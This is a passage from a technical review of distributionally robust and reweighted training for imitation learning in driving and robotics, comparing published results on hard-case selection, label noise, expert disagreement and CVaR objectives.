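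Boosting is the closest of these methods to a DRO adversary, because it repeatedly adds weight where the policy's own error is high. It did far worse than no weighting. Boosting differs from DRO in other ways, such as combining several policies, but the result is still a reason for caution about adding weight, moment by moment, wherever the loss is highest.

### Selecting segments by predicted danger

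Simulating a new policy in millions of scenes takes a lot of computation. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) instead predict which scenes will be dangerous. They trained a difficulty model on recorded scenes in which Waymo had already simulated its experimental planners, 5,600 with a collision or near-miss and 80,000 without one. The model predicts from the recording whether a scene will lead to a collision or near-miss.

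They then sorted more than 5 million ten-second segments into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty and sampled from the groups at different rates. The policy learned by cloning combined with adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the expert's and the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. The table gives results on 20,000 randomly chosen test segments, averaged over ten training runs. A failure means colliding, leaving the road or leaving the route. Progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the expert's distance.

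| Training segments | Share from the hardest tenth | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of the data | 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Gradual shift to hard segments | 10%, rising to about 35% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Fixed emphasis on hard segments | 57% | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Hardest tenth only | 100% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest 1% only | 100% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
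| Easiest tenth only | 0% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |

Training on the whole dataset produced a failure rate of 3.33%, no better than training on a random tenth of it, so more ordinary driving data had no measurable benefit. Emphasising hard segments reduced collisions by about a fifth, and the gradual shift had the fewest failures overall.

The two stronger schemes, fixed emphasis and training only on the hardest tenth, did best on the hardest tenth and the hardest 1% of test segments. But on easy segments they did no better than random sampling, and in some cases worse, and their policies were especially likely to leave the road or the route. The gradual shift avoided these problems but gained less on the hardest segments.

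The difficulty scores in these schemes come from other planners' simulated failures and stay fixed throughout training, so none of the schemes is DRO. However, the scores measure danger more directly than weights based on an imitation loss.

In most of these tests, other cars replay their recorded paths whatever the policy does. The researchers also tested two of the policies in busier scenes where some cars could react. The policy with fixed emphasis had a failure rate of 2.13%, compared with 3.05% for the one with random sampling, but it also made less progress (75.5% compared with 84.6%). Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from covering less ground.

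### A test of DRO in driving

True DRO seems to be scarce in driving imitation, but Bronstein and colleagues include a test of it in their appendix. Every 1,000 training steps, their program sets the probability of drawing from group $i$ in proportion to $e^{\gamma L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the policy's recent average loss on that group. It then multiplies each loss by

$$\left(\frac{1}{N q_i}\right)^{\beta},$$

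where $q_i$ is the group's probability and $N = 10$ is the number of groups. With $\beta = 1$, these multipliers are the exact importance weights for the natural mix of driving. They cancel the change in sampling, so training minimises the ordinary average loss. The DRO version lets the weights depart from these exact values, by more when a setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 is larger. The paper doesn't give a formula for the resulting weights.

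The table shows the results with $\beta = 1$.

| Departure allowed | Collisions, $\gamma = 0.1$ | Failures, $\gamma = 0.1$ | Collisions, $\gamma = 1$ | Failures, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63% | 3.28% | 1.99% | 3.93% |
| $\rho = 0.05$ | 1.16% | 2.83% | 1.58% | 3.31% |
| $\rho = 0.25$ | 1.49% | 3.25% | 1.65% | 3.70% |
| $\rho = 1$ | 1.65% | 3.43% | 2.33% | 5.14% |

A small departure helped at both sampling settings, but the largest did more harm than good. The lowest failure rate of any variant on the full test set was 2.83%, compared with 3.28% for random sampling. But that rate is the best of nine DRO settings, each with only four to nine training runs, and it is within the margin of error of the gradual shift's 2.92%.

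Both policies in the first row minimise the same average loss, yet steeper sampling raised failures from 3.28% to 3.93%. With $\gamma = 1$, the program drew at least 75% of its segments from the hardest group, so the other nine groups needed large multipliers to make up for being sampled less. By the formula for fixed weights, the effective sample size was at most 31% of the samples drawn, which probably explains the higher failure rate.

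Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the multipliers but keeps the extra emphasis. This version, called prioritised sampling in the paper, gives the groups approximately the exponential weights of DRO with a KL penalty and a temperature of $1/\gamma$. The match isn't exact because part of the loss comes from the adversarial network, which keeps changing. With $\gamma = 1$, this version had collisions in 1.06% of segments, the lowest rate of all 23 variants in the paper, and failures in 2.88%. Its progress was the same as with random sampling.

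I find this the most encouraging result for loss-based weights in driving, because ten runs support it and the car didn't become safer by driving less distance. The groups with the highest predicted danger also had the highest losses, so the adversary was adding weight to the right segments. However, the paper's table of DRO results covers only the whole test set, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hardest cases.

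### When the demonstrations run out

Reweighting can't teach a driving policy recoveries that the recordings lack, such as how to get clear of a parked van once the car is too close. Reinforcement learning can, because the policy practises in a simulator and gets a reward that depends on the results of its actions.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combines imitation learning and reinforcement learning in a method called BC-SAC. Its safety reward is zero while the car is at least a metre from any other vehicle, and falls as the car gets closer. At 0.4 metres the reward is −0.6, even if the policy's action is close to the recorded one. A similar term keeps the car away from the edge of the road, and a cloning loss keeps its driving humanlike.

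The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and the same kind of difficulty model, trained on the same number of labelled scenes. They used the hardest 10% and the hardest 1% of segments as separate training sets, with no worst-case objective. The table gives the rate of failures (collisions or leaving the road), averaged over three runs.

| Method | Training data | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress |
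|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All | 9.74% | 6.72% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Cloning | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 7.84% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72% | 2.88% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 1% | 3.61% | 2.96% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

The difficulty bands come from a different period of driving than the "all segments" test set, so comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row.

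Training only on the hardest tenth of the data cut cloning's failures on the hardest 1% of segments by 41% and improved results across all segments. Narrowing the training data further made cloning worse everywhere, including on the hardest 1%. Adding reinforcement learning without selection cut failures on those segments by 62%, and using both cut them by 73%. Selection therefore helped with or without a reward, but less than adding the reward did.

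The decline may have occurred because cloning had too little data, rather than because the demonstrations lacked recoveries. The hardest 1% contained only 40,000 training segments, compared with 400,000 in the hardest 10%. Keeping the rest of the data at a low weight might have prevented the decline.

Adversarial imitation lets the policy practice driving in simulation but gives no reward for safety, so it helps separate the effect of practice from that of the reward. When trained on the hardest 10% of segments, it failed on 4.21% of the hardest 1%. That is about halfway between cloning at 5.79% and BC-SAC at 2.59%, which suggests that practice and the reward contributed about equally, although the methods also differed in other details. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. Adversarial imitation clipped another object 16 times and BC-SAC 8 times, which may be because copying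 a driver closely gives little incentive to avoid a small scrape.

Reinforcement learning had drawbacks in ordinary driving. On all segments, adversarial imitation trained on the hardest 10% failed less often than BC-SAC (2.45% against 2.81%) and made more progress. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly reducing safety. Reinforcement learning without any cloning did worse than both, with 5.60% failures and 71% progress when trained on the same data.

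### Weighting moments or whole scenarios

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on recordings, also depends on which recordings the program draws. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compares six fixed ways to emphasise important driving. The policy learns from rewards that the program computes for the recorded driving, and imitation only steadies the first fifth of training, so the method isn't imitation learning. It also isn't DRO, because the scores that set the emphasis are fixed before the policy's training starts.

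One score uses hand-defined signs of danger, such as sudden braking. Another measures disagreement between five cloned policies, and a third measures how rare the driver's action was. Each score applies either to single moments or to whole scenarios. The table lists collision rates.

| Score | Weights on moments | Weights on scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% |
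| Rare actions | 6.5% | 9.0% |

With no weighting, the rate was 16.0%, or 14.0% with the imitation term. Whichever score was used, weighting moments prevented more collisions than weighting scenarios. Guillen-Perez concludes that scenario weights are better for longer-term planning, which is plausible because they keep each critical moment together with what led up to it. The results clearly support this only for scores based on signs of danger, where the average distance from the planned route fell from 0.30 to 0.18 metres. With disagreement scores, that distance was smaller when moments were weighted.

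The study reports 1,000 test scenarios, enough to measure rates in steps of 0.1 percentage points. But all 32 of its failure and success rates are multiples of 0.5 points, so the author either rounded them or used fewer scenarios. The study also gives no separate results for ordinary driving, and it is a single-author preprint that needs replication.

### Adding recoveries instead of weight

Engineers can also create the missing examples. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) synthesised variations on the expert's driving and added losses that penalised collisions and leaving the road, neither of which appeared in the recordings. The resulting policy could drive a real car. The perturbations in the CW-ERM experiments follow the same idea and had a larger effect than the weights.

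*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) lets the policy drive until an expert has to take over, then trains it on the moments before and after the takeover, including the expert's recovery. A further stage of reinforcement learning trains the policy in a reconstruction of the same scene. Like a DRO adversary, this method focuses training on hard cases, but it also adds new information about what to do in each one.

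*DriveZero* (2026) trains a driver by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from recordings. A camera-based policy then imitates that driver instead of a human. Its developers say the simulated driver already outperforms the human demonstrations. If so, the final step could still be imitation, with demonstrations that include recoveries no human recorded.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically solve rare cases. Most recent methods for driving score a group of attempts against one another, as in the mathematics training described earlier, so a group is uninformative if every attempt gets the same reward. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that designing rewards and exploration to keep these groups informative is a central open problem.

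*Poutine* (2025) applied this kind of training to a 3-billion-parameter model and improved its score on WOD-E2E, Waymo's benchmark of rare driving events. The benchmark has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, about 22 hours of driving, so even a large collection of rare events has few examples of each kind.

### What makes a test hard?

The choice of hard cases affects which planner looks best. Test14-Hard is a widely used set of scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset. For each of 14 scene types, it contains the 20 scenes out of 100 on which PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, did worst. This selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage and doesn't guarantee that the scenes are rare.

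In *CAFE-AD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested planners on nuPlan in simulations where other cars react. About 45% of nuPlan's scenes are static, and a policy trained on them may stay still when it should go. CAFE-AD addresses this without changing any loss weights. It removes less relevant parts of the policy's internal description of the scene and mixes features from other kinds of scene into the common ones. It scored 65.3, compared with 58.7 for PLUTO, the planner it builds on. Adding post-processing, which checks the final planned path, raised CAFE-AD's score to 78.2, a larger gain than the change in training produced.

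A replay of the human drivers scored only 68.8 on the same test. A replayed car can't respond when other cars depart from the recording, so this lower score doesn't mean that the planner drives better than people. When the other cars also followed their recorded paths, the human replay scored 86.0 and CAFE-AD scored 76.0. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the hard set, so any loss of performance in ordinary scenes is unknown.

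Tests of motion forecasting, which predicts where other road users will go, can identify hard cases without relying on one planner's weaknesses. *SAIL* (2026) ranks the test samples by error separately for each model and averages the error over that model's worst 1% to 5%. This average is a CVaR, and it can be calculated for models trained without DRO. For PGP, an earlier forecasting model, the error in the final predicted position averaged 2.5 metres over all samples and 21.9 metres over the worst 1%.

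A car can also guard against bad forecasts while it drives, without reweighting the training loss. In *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022) use an ensemble of networks to estimate the forecast uncertainty caused by scarce training data, then plan for the worst case within that uncertainty.

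## When does a high loss mislead the weights?

In Bronstein and colleagues' driving test, the most dangerous segments also had the highest losses, so weighting by loss emphasised the right segments. But a loss can also be high because the recorded action is wrong or because experts disagree. Loss-based weights can also miss a rare case if the network has memorised it, which makes its loss low, or if its loss is averaged with those of a large group.

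### Mistakes in the demonstrations

The hardest of the ten example demonstrations, with a loss of 2.0, could show either a careful driver's only emergency stop or a driver pressing the wrong pedal. Exponential weights at temperature 1 give it 41% of the total weight in both cases.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much such errors matter using COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, two forms of DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining records, DRO was stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training got slightly worse, but DRO got much worse.

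The results with flipped labels are stronger evidence than the results from removing the hardest fifth of the data, because removing those records also makes the losses more equal. That brings DRO closer to average-loss training whether or not the removed records were wrong.

### Discarding the highest losses

DORO, the method Zhai and colleagues propose, sorts the losses in each batch, discards the top fraction $\epsilon$, and computes the worst case over the rest. With $\epsilon = 10\%$ and CVaR of the worst 20%, it would discard the example demonstration with loss 2.0. The robust loss would fall from 1.25 to 0.32, and that demonstration would have no influence on the training step, which is desirable if it shows someone pressing the wrong pedal but harmful if it shows an emergency stop.

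The table gives accuracy on the worst group for COMPAS, for recognising blond hair in the celebrity photographs (CelebA), and for detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments).

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with discarding | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
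| Chi-squared DRO with discarding | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Discarding examples raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although several of the gains are within the margin of error. So discarding them can help a small group, presumably because most of the discarded photographs and comments had wrong or meaningless labels.

However, the margin for error is narrow. On CelebA, where the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, discarding 0.5% worked best with the other settings fixed, and discarding more eventually lowered worst-group accuracy. In a driving log where rare events make up 0.03% of the data, discarding 0.5% could remove all of them, because it is more than 16 times their share.

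The theory gives little reassurance for groups this small. If $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ limits the average squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$, the second term is about $27\sigma$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ would have to be below 0.04 for this to rule anything out.

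In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that DORO's guarantee covers the exact minimiser of its objective, and nobody has shown that the training algorithm gets close to it. They also point out that CVaR keeps the samples that outlier-robust estimation would discard. Their method treats errors in the training data and later changes in the world as separate problems. It estimates the average training step so that a few corrupted samples can't move the estimate far, and the method's error grows only with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. But the proof covers models that apply a convex loss to a weighted sum of the inputs, which excludes neural network policies. The uncertainty set also allows inputs to move by a limited average distance instead of allowing demonstrations to be reweighted.

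### Checking against trusted demonstrations

Something other than the loss has to separate the wrong pedal from the emergency stop. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use a small set of demonstrations that someone has verified. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell verified runs from runs in the main dataset. If $d$ is the discriminator's probability that a run is verified, the run's weight is

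$$w = \min\left(2,\ \max\left(0.001,\ \frac{d}{1-d}\right)\right).$$

With an ideal discriminator whose output is $d$, $d/(1-d)$ is the exact importance weight for moving from the contaminated data to clean data. The weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Unlike DRO weights, they fall when a demonstration is less likely to be clean, regardless of its loss.

The method also has difficulty with rare cases. If a situation occurs in 0.03% of runs, a verified set of 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of not including it. The discriminator may then treat the situation as a sign of corruption and reduce the weight of every correct demonstration of it.

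Pandian and Baheri tested the method on simulated locomotion after adding noise to actions or sensor readings, shuffling later states, or reversing rewards. The verified set contained 20% of the expert runs, which is a lot to check by hand. Their method kept over 80% of its clean-data performance with up to 60% of the runs corrupted, while plain cloning declined steadily.

Some of the results are hard to explain. When every run's actions were corrupted, the method still scored above 10,000 on HalfCheetah, against about 2,500 for plain cloning. There were no clean runs to favour, and the paper states that the verified set wasn't used to train the policy. The theory doesn't apply there. To avoid bias with a corrupted share $\alpha$, the cap on the weights must be at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, so a cap of 2 is enough only up to 50% corruption. Raising the cap to 5 would allow up to 80%, but it would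 also multiply the effect of discriminator errors in the bound by four.

One could combine the two kinds of weight by centring the uncertainty set on the ratio $\hat r_i$ estimated from the verified set. This gives $w_i \propto \hat r_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, as with a forecast of the target. At temperature 1, a suspect run with a ratio of 0.001 and a loss of 2.0 gets less than 1% of the weight of a trusted run with a loss of 0.1. Pandian and Baheri did not test this combination.

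Changing the loss can also reduce the influence of extreme errors. *Reshaping Action Error Distributions for Reliable Vision-Language-Action Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that draws similar action errors together. Its pull on an error at a scaled distance $c$ from the rest is proportional to $c\,e^{-c^2/2}$, so it is about 450 times weaker at a distance of 4 than at 1. The objective still includes the ordinary squared error, so outliers keep some influence.

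In simulation, the added term raised a robot policy's average success under all four kinds of noise the researchers tried, two in the images and two in the actions. They also gave five tasks 40 demonstrations each and cut five others to 10, 4 or 1. The term helped with 10 and 4 demonstrations, but the benefit faded with 1. According to their analysis, errors from the common tasks can dominate the term when they overlap with errors from the rare ones, and at a ratio of 40 to 1 even slight overlap is enough.

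### Experts who disagree

Demonstrations can also have a high loss when every expert acted correctly. Suppose drivers at a fork go left 90% of the time and right 10%, for reasons that the policy can't observe. The best possible policy matches these shares and has an average logarithmic loss of $-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 = 0.33$, which more training can't reduce.

An adversary that weights single demonstrations still pushes the policy away from those shares of 0.9 left and 0.1 right. Each left turn has a loss of 0.11 and each right turn a loss of 2.30. At temperature 1, the exponential weight is proportional to $e^{\ell}$, which is one divided by the policy's probability for the recorded action. That value is 1.11 for a left turn and 10 for a right turn. Multiplying by the shares gives $0.9 \times 1.11 = 0.1 \times 10$, so left and right turns are equally common in the reweighted data.

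The policy then moves towards the right turn until the two sides balance. If $p_a$ is the share of experts who chose action $a$, DRO minimises $\sum_a p_a\,\pi_a^{-1/\lambda}$ over the policy's probabilities $\pi_a$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives

$$\pi_a \propto p_a^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

The policy turns right 25% of the time at temperature 1 and 45% of the time at temperature 0.1. This may be harmless if both roads are fine. But if the 10% of demonstrations that turned right were mistakes, the policy at temperature 1 would make them two and a half times as often as the demonstrators did. A policy that always takes its most probable action would still turn left, because the formula preserves the order of the choices.

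Changing the mix of actions at the fork goes beyond covariate shift, which changes only the mix of situations. One way to prevent this is to let the adversary weight only situations, or groups of similar ones, so that left and right turns at the fork always have the same weight.

At a fork where 90% of drivers go one way and 10% go the other, a policy that matches this split still has a loss of 0.33, while a road with no choice has a loss of zero. At temperature 0.1, each demonstration at the fork gets about 26 times the weight of one on that road, although the policy is already as good as possible on both. Subtracting the achievable loss, as excess-loss methods try to do, removes this extra weight if the achievable loss is estimated accurately. Sometimes better inputs solve the problem more directly. If the drivers chose their direction based on their destinations, giving the policy the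 planned route removes the disagreement.

### Networks that fit every demonstration

A large network can also cause the opposite failure, in which the losses are too low to be useful. If it has memorised the data, a common case may have a loss of 0.001 and a rare one 0.003. At temperature 1, their exponential weights differ by 0.2%. A fixed radius would still separate the weights, but such small differences in loss are weak evidence of how the policy will handle a new rare case.

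Even very unequal weights may not change the final policy. One example is a linear policy with more parameters than demonstrations, trained from zero with squared error. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each recorded input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the parameters remain a combination of the recorded inputs, and only one such combination reproduces all the recorded actions exactly. Every set of weights that brings the training loss to zero therefore gives the same final policy, even if the weights change during training, as they do in DRO.

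Classification works slightly differently, because the logarithmic loss approaches zero without reaching it. Let the margin $m$ measure how strongly the network favours the right answer. For large margins the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. This matters when margins are around 5, but much less once they reach 100. For linear classifiers, theory predicts that training approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends only on where the samples lie, not on their weights.

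This prediction motivated Byrd and Lipton's cat-and-dog experiments. After long training, their 17 differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test photograph 82% of the time on average. Networks with the same loss weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The first figure uses a majority vote over nine starts for each weighting, which removes some randomness, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the loss weights mattered no more than the random start.

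*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the effect formally and extends the explanation to weights learned along with the model. Weights can still matter when training is finite. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their influence on performance with new data then depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance the training and target distributions.

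The margin formula also helps explain the remedies. Early stopping ends training while $\log w$ is still large compared with the margin, and a penalty on large parameters stops the margin from growing. Group DRO needed such a penalty to help the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour test. Byrd and Lipton object that the penalty's strength then controls how much the weights matter, and that there is no principled way to choose it for that purpose. They found that batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also restored some of the weights' effect, though why is still unclear.

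In classification, a loss that falls as $1/m^2$ instead of exponentially can help, because a weight of 16 is then equivalent to dividing the margin $m$ by 4, however large the margin becomes. This wouldn't help the linear policy above, which fits its actions exactly.

Few studies seem to have tested the fading effect directly in imitation rather than classification. Available results suggest that weights often still matter when robot training stops. Seo and colleagues' weighted neural policies scored about twice as high as plain cloning on rebalanced locomotion data, and overfitting the reference model in Re-Mix made the resulting weights worse. Neither experiment involved training differently weighted policies for a very long time.

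### Rare cases that nobody has labelled

CVaR needs no group labels, so unlike group DRO it can single out a rare case inside a large group. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share, the CVaR of the worst fraction $\alpha$ is at least as high as the average loss on any group, because the adversary could put all its weight on that group. Minimising CVaR therefore limits every group's loss, including groups nobody has thought of.

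In practice, such a small fraction may not train well. Matching $\alpha$ to the smallest CelebA group would give 0.8%, but with discarding, Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy at 25%. At that setting, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the data. Although they trained without group labels, they still needed them on validation data to choose their settings and decide which version of each model to keep. None of the rules they tried for choosing without labels, such as taking the lowest CVaR, worked satisfactorily.

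Two-stage methods use a first model's errors as a substitute for labels. An engineer trains a model briefly, lists the demonstrations it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those. CW-ERM follows this pattern with simulated driving failures. The first model's training has to stop early because a model that has memorised the data makes no errors on it.

Suppose the first model misses 80 of the 100 braking moments in a log of 10,000 moments, and also gets 120 ordinary moments wrong. Giving these 200 moments 20 times the weight raises braking from 1% to 11.7% of the total weight, without anyone labelling the braking moments. But if 50 of the ordinary errors are recording mistakes, their share rises from 0.5% to 7.2%. The method also gives no extra weight to the 20 braking moments that the first model got right.

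### Balancing known behaviours

Even with labels, someone has to decide how much weight each group should get. Parekh and colleagues study this for robots, using a theorem about a very simple policy. Each behaviour $i$ has an average action of $\theta_i s$ in situation $s$, and the robot must use a single number $\theta$ for all of them. If the situations have the same average squared size in every behaviour, plain cloning gives

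$$\theta = \sum_i \rho_i\,\theta_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the behaviour's share of the data. The proof sets the derivative of the average squared error to zero. Equal weights would only shift the compromise, as they did for the car with one brake pressure for two roads, so the theorem shows how imbalance biases such a policy but not that reweighting repairs it.

Their experiments used a simulated robot arm that either picked up a block from one of three places or chose between opening a drawer and moving a slider. They trained each policy ten times and ran it 100 times. Reducing a behaviour's share of the demonstrations significantly lowered its success rate in all five cases.

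The researchers then compared ways to rebalance the data. Every method except equal weighting applies group DRO to the gap between a behaviour's loss and a target loss. The table includes a picking test in which a third of the demonstrations were deliberately poor.

| Method | Target loss | Weight on poor demonstrations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | None | 33% | Favours common behaviours |
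| Equal weights | None | Not tested | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Zero target | 0 | 50% | Can fixate on the hardest behaviour |
| Re-Mix | Loss of an ordinary policy | 53% | Can favour poor demonstrations |
| Meta-gradient | Estimated best loss | 6% | Accurate copying may not mean success |

Repeating the scarce demonstrations to equalise the weights worked about as well as collecting balanced data, except for blocks on the right. A switch often blocked the arm's path there, and the robot needed more varied examples rather than repeated ones. Re-Mix greatly improved the scarce slider behaviour when the demonstrations were good, but made drawer opening worse. When poor demonstrations were mixed in, it lowered success on all five behaviours, significantly on four.

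Parekh and colleagues attribute this failure to a reference policy that learned the plentiful good demonstrations well. But by their formula, that should have increased the weight on the good demonstrations. In the picking test, the reference policy's loss was lower on the poor demonstrations (0.52) than on the good ones (0.93), so the poor ones appeared to have more room for improvement.

Their meta-gradient method instead searches for the data mixture that best teaches each behaviour.

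1. Pick a behaviour $i$ and take one training step on the current mixture of all the data.
2. Calculate how the loss on $i$ after that step depends on each weight in the mixture.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and repeat until they settle.
4. Record the loss on $i$ as its target, and do the same for the other behaviours.
5. Run group DRO with these targets, then train the final policy on the resulting mixture.

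In step 2, the weight on behaviour $j$ rises if a training step on $j$ also lowers the loss on $i$. The method can therefore improve middle picks by training on left-side ones. A search limited to each behaviour's own data would miss this option.

In the picking test with poor demonstrations, the method significantly beat the zero target in all three positions and Re-Mix in two of them. For the drawer and slider, the differences between methods weren't significant. With good but unbalanced demonstrations, it was the only method that significantly improved on plain cloning for all five behaviours.

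The targets may not be the lowest achievable losses, though the paper describes them that way. For picking, the estimates were 1.89 on poor demonstrations and 1.51 on good ones, well above the losses the ordinary reference policy had already reached. If both sets of figures use the same scale, the estimates are too high to be the lowest achievable. The method may have worked because it set a more lenient target for the poor data. It also needed the data to be split into good and poor groups beforehand, though the groups didn't have to be labeled.

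Parekh and colleagues report that weights chosen by hand still did better than the learned ones. They attribute the remaining gap to the loss itself, because a robot can loosely copy the drop into a large bin and still succeed, while a small error ruins a throw at a moving target. They suggest starting with lenient targets and adjusting them with human feedback on whether the robot succeeds.

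## Does a lower worst-case loss mean fewer bad outcomes?

A lower worst-case loss doesn't guarantee fewer bad outcomes, because the loss measures how closely a robot copies demonstrations, which doesn't determine whether it succeeds. Papers use "worst case" for at least four different measures. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss on any group. Robot studies often report the lowest success rate on any task. Other papers report the mean score over the worst fraction of runs (a CVaR) or count a specific type of failure, such as collisions.

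These measures can rank policies differently. Suppose two policies each attempt four delivery tasks, 100 times per task. A run scores 100 for a delivery, 50 if the robot stops safely without delivering, and 0 if it hits something. Policy A fails 12 times, always on the same task, with six safe stops and six collisions. Policy B fails eight times on each task, for a total of 30 safe stops and two collisions. These figures and the losses in the table are invented.

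| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average loss on any task | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| Lowest success rate on any task | 88% | 92% | B |
| Mean score of the worst 10% of runs | 77.5 | 57.5 | A |
| Collisions in 400 runs | 6 | 2 | B |

Policy A does well on the worst 10% of runs because 28 of those 40 runs are successful deliveries. On the worst 1% (four runs), A scores 0 and B scores 25. So the ranking can reverse even under a single measure when the fraction changes.

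### Why a loss on actions can miss the worst runs

Suppose a driving policy is half a metre off the human driver's line on an empty road. When it passes a cyclist whom the driver cleared by 10 centimetres, it is 10 centimetres too close. The squared losses are 0.25 and 0.01, so DRO puts more weight on the empty road. Training can then cut the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.01 while the car still hits the cyclist.

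An average loss also doesn't show how errors are spread across runs. One policy might make a single error in each of 100 runs and recover every time. Another might make 20 errors in each of five runs and none in the other 95. Both average one error per run, but only the second has disastrous runs.

In Seo and colleagues' Four Rooms tests, lower error rates didn't reliably bring better outcomes, which is consistent with the weak correlation in their locomotion tests. Adversarially weighted cloning had a lower error rate than plain cloning on all eight datasets, averaging 9.5% against 10.7%, but its average score over the worst quarter of episodes was almost the same. On the Room 1 dataset, DrilDICE had a higher error rate than adversarially weighted cloning (8.3% against 7.9%) but scored 80.2 in the worst quarter, against 63.4. The researchers measured these errors in the situations that each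 policy reached by itself, so covariate shift can't explain the mismatch.

### Penalising the worst runs

Some imitation methods apply CVaR to the cost of a whole run instead of the loss on a single action. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator network compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's. Bronstein and colleagues' driving tests also used adversarial imitation. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found that GAIL policies had more runs with very high cost than the expert on several simulated tasks, including Hopper and Humanoid.

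Their method adds a penalty on those runs. Let $C$ be the total cost of a run, with each step's cost based on the discriminator's output. The mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

At the minimum, $\nu$ is the cost that separates the worst fraction of runs from the rest. RAIL sets $\alpha = 0.1$ and adds $k$ times this CVaR to GAIL's objective, so a larger $k$ puts more emphasis on bad runs. Santara and colleagues tuned $k$ for each task. The weights are the same as in CVaR over demonstrations, but they apply to runs that the policy produces, so RAIL has to run the policy in a simulator or in the real environment.

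RAIL had a lower CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks. On Hopper, the mean reward in the worst tenth of runs was 3,728 for RAIL, 1,348 for GAIL and 2,675 for the expert. But each figure averages only about five runs, the worst tenth of 50. Three expert runs with rewards near 3,755 and two early falls with rewards near 1,055 would produce the expert's average, so RAIL's apparent lead over the expert may be luck.

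Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL program and didn't find such poor results in its worst runs. They also object that RAIL compares the policy's worst runs with the expert's average behaviour. Their own method, RS-GAIL, aims for the lowest average cost among policies whose worst runs are no worse than the expert's:

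$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\text{expert}}).$$

The expert's cost function is unknown, so training uses the one that makes the policy look worst relative to the expert.

Matching the expert's average behaviour provably isn't enough to match the expert's CVaR. If the learner's frequencies of situations and actions differ from the expert's by a distance $\delta$, the gap in CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs can be $\delta/\alpha$ or more, because the whole difference may fall in those runs. For the worst 5% of runs, $\delta/\alpha$ is 20 times $\delta$.

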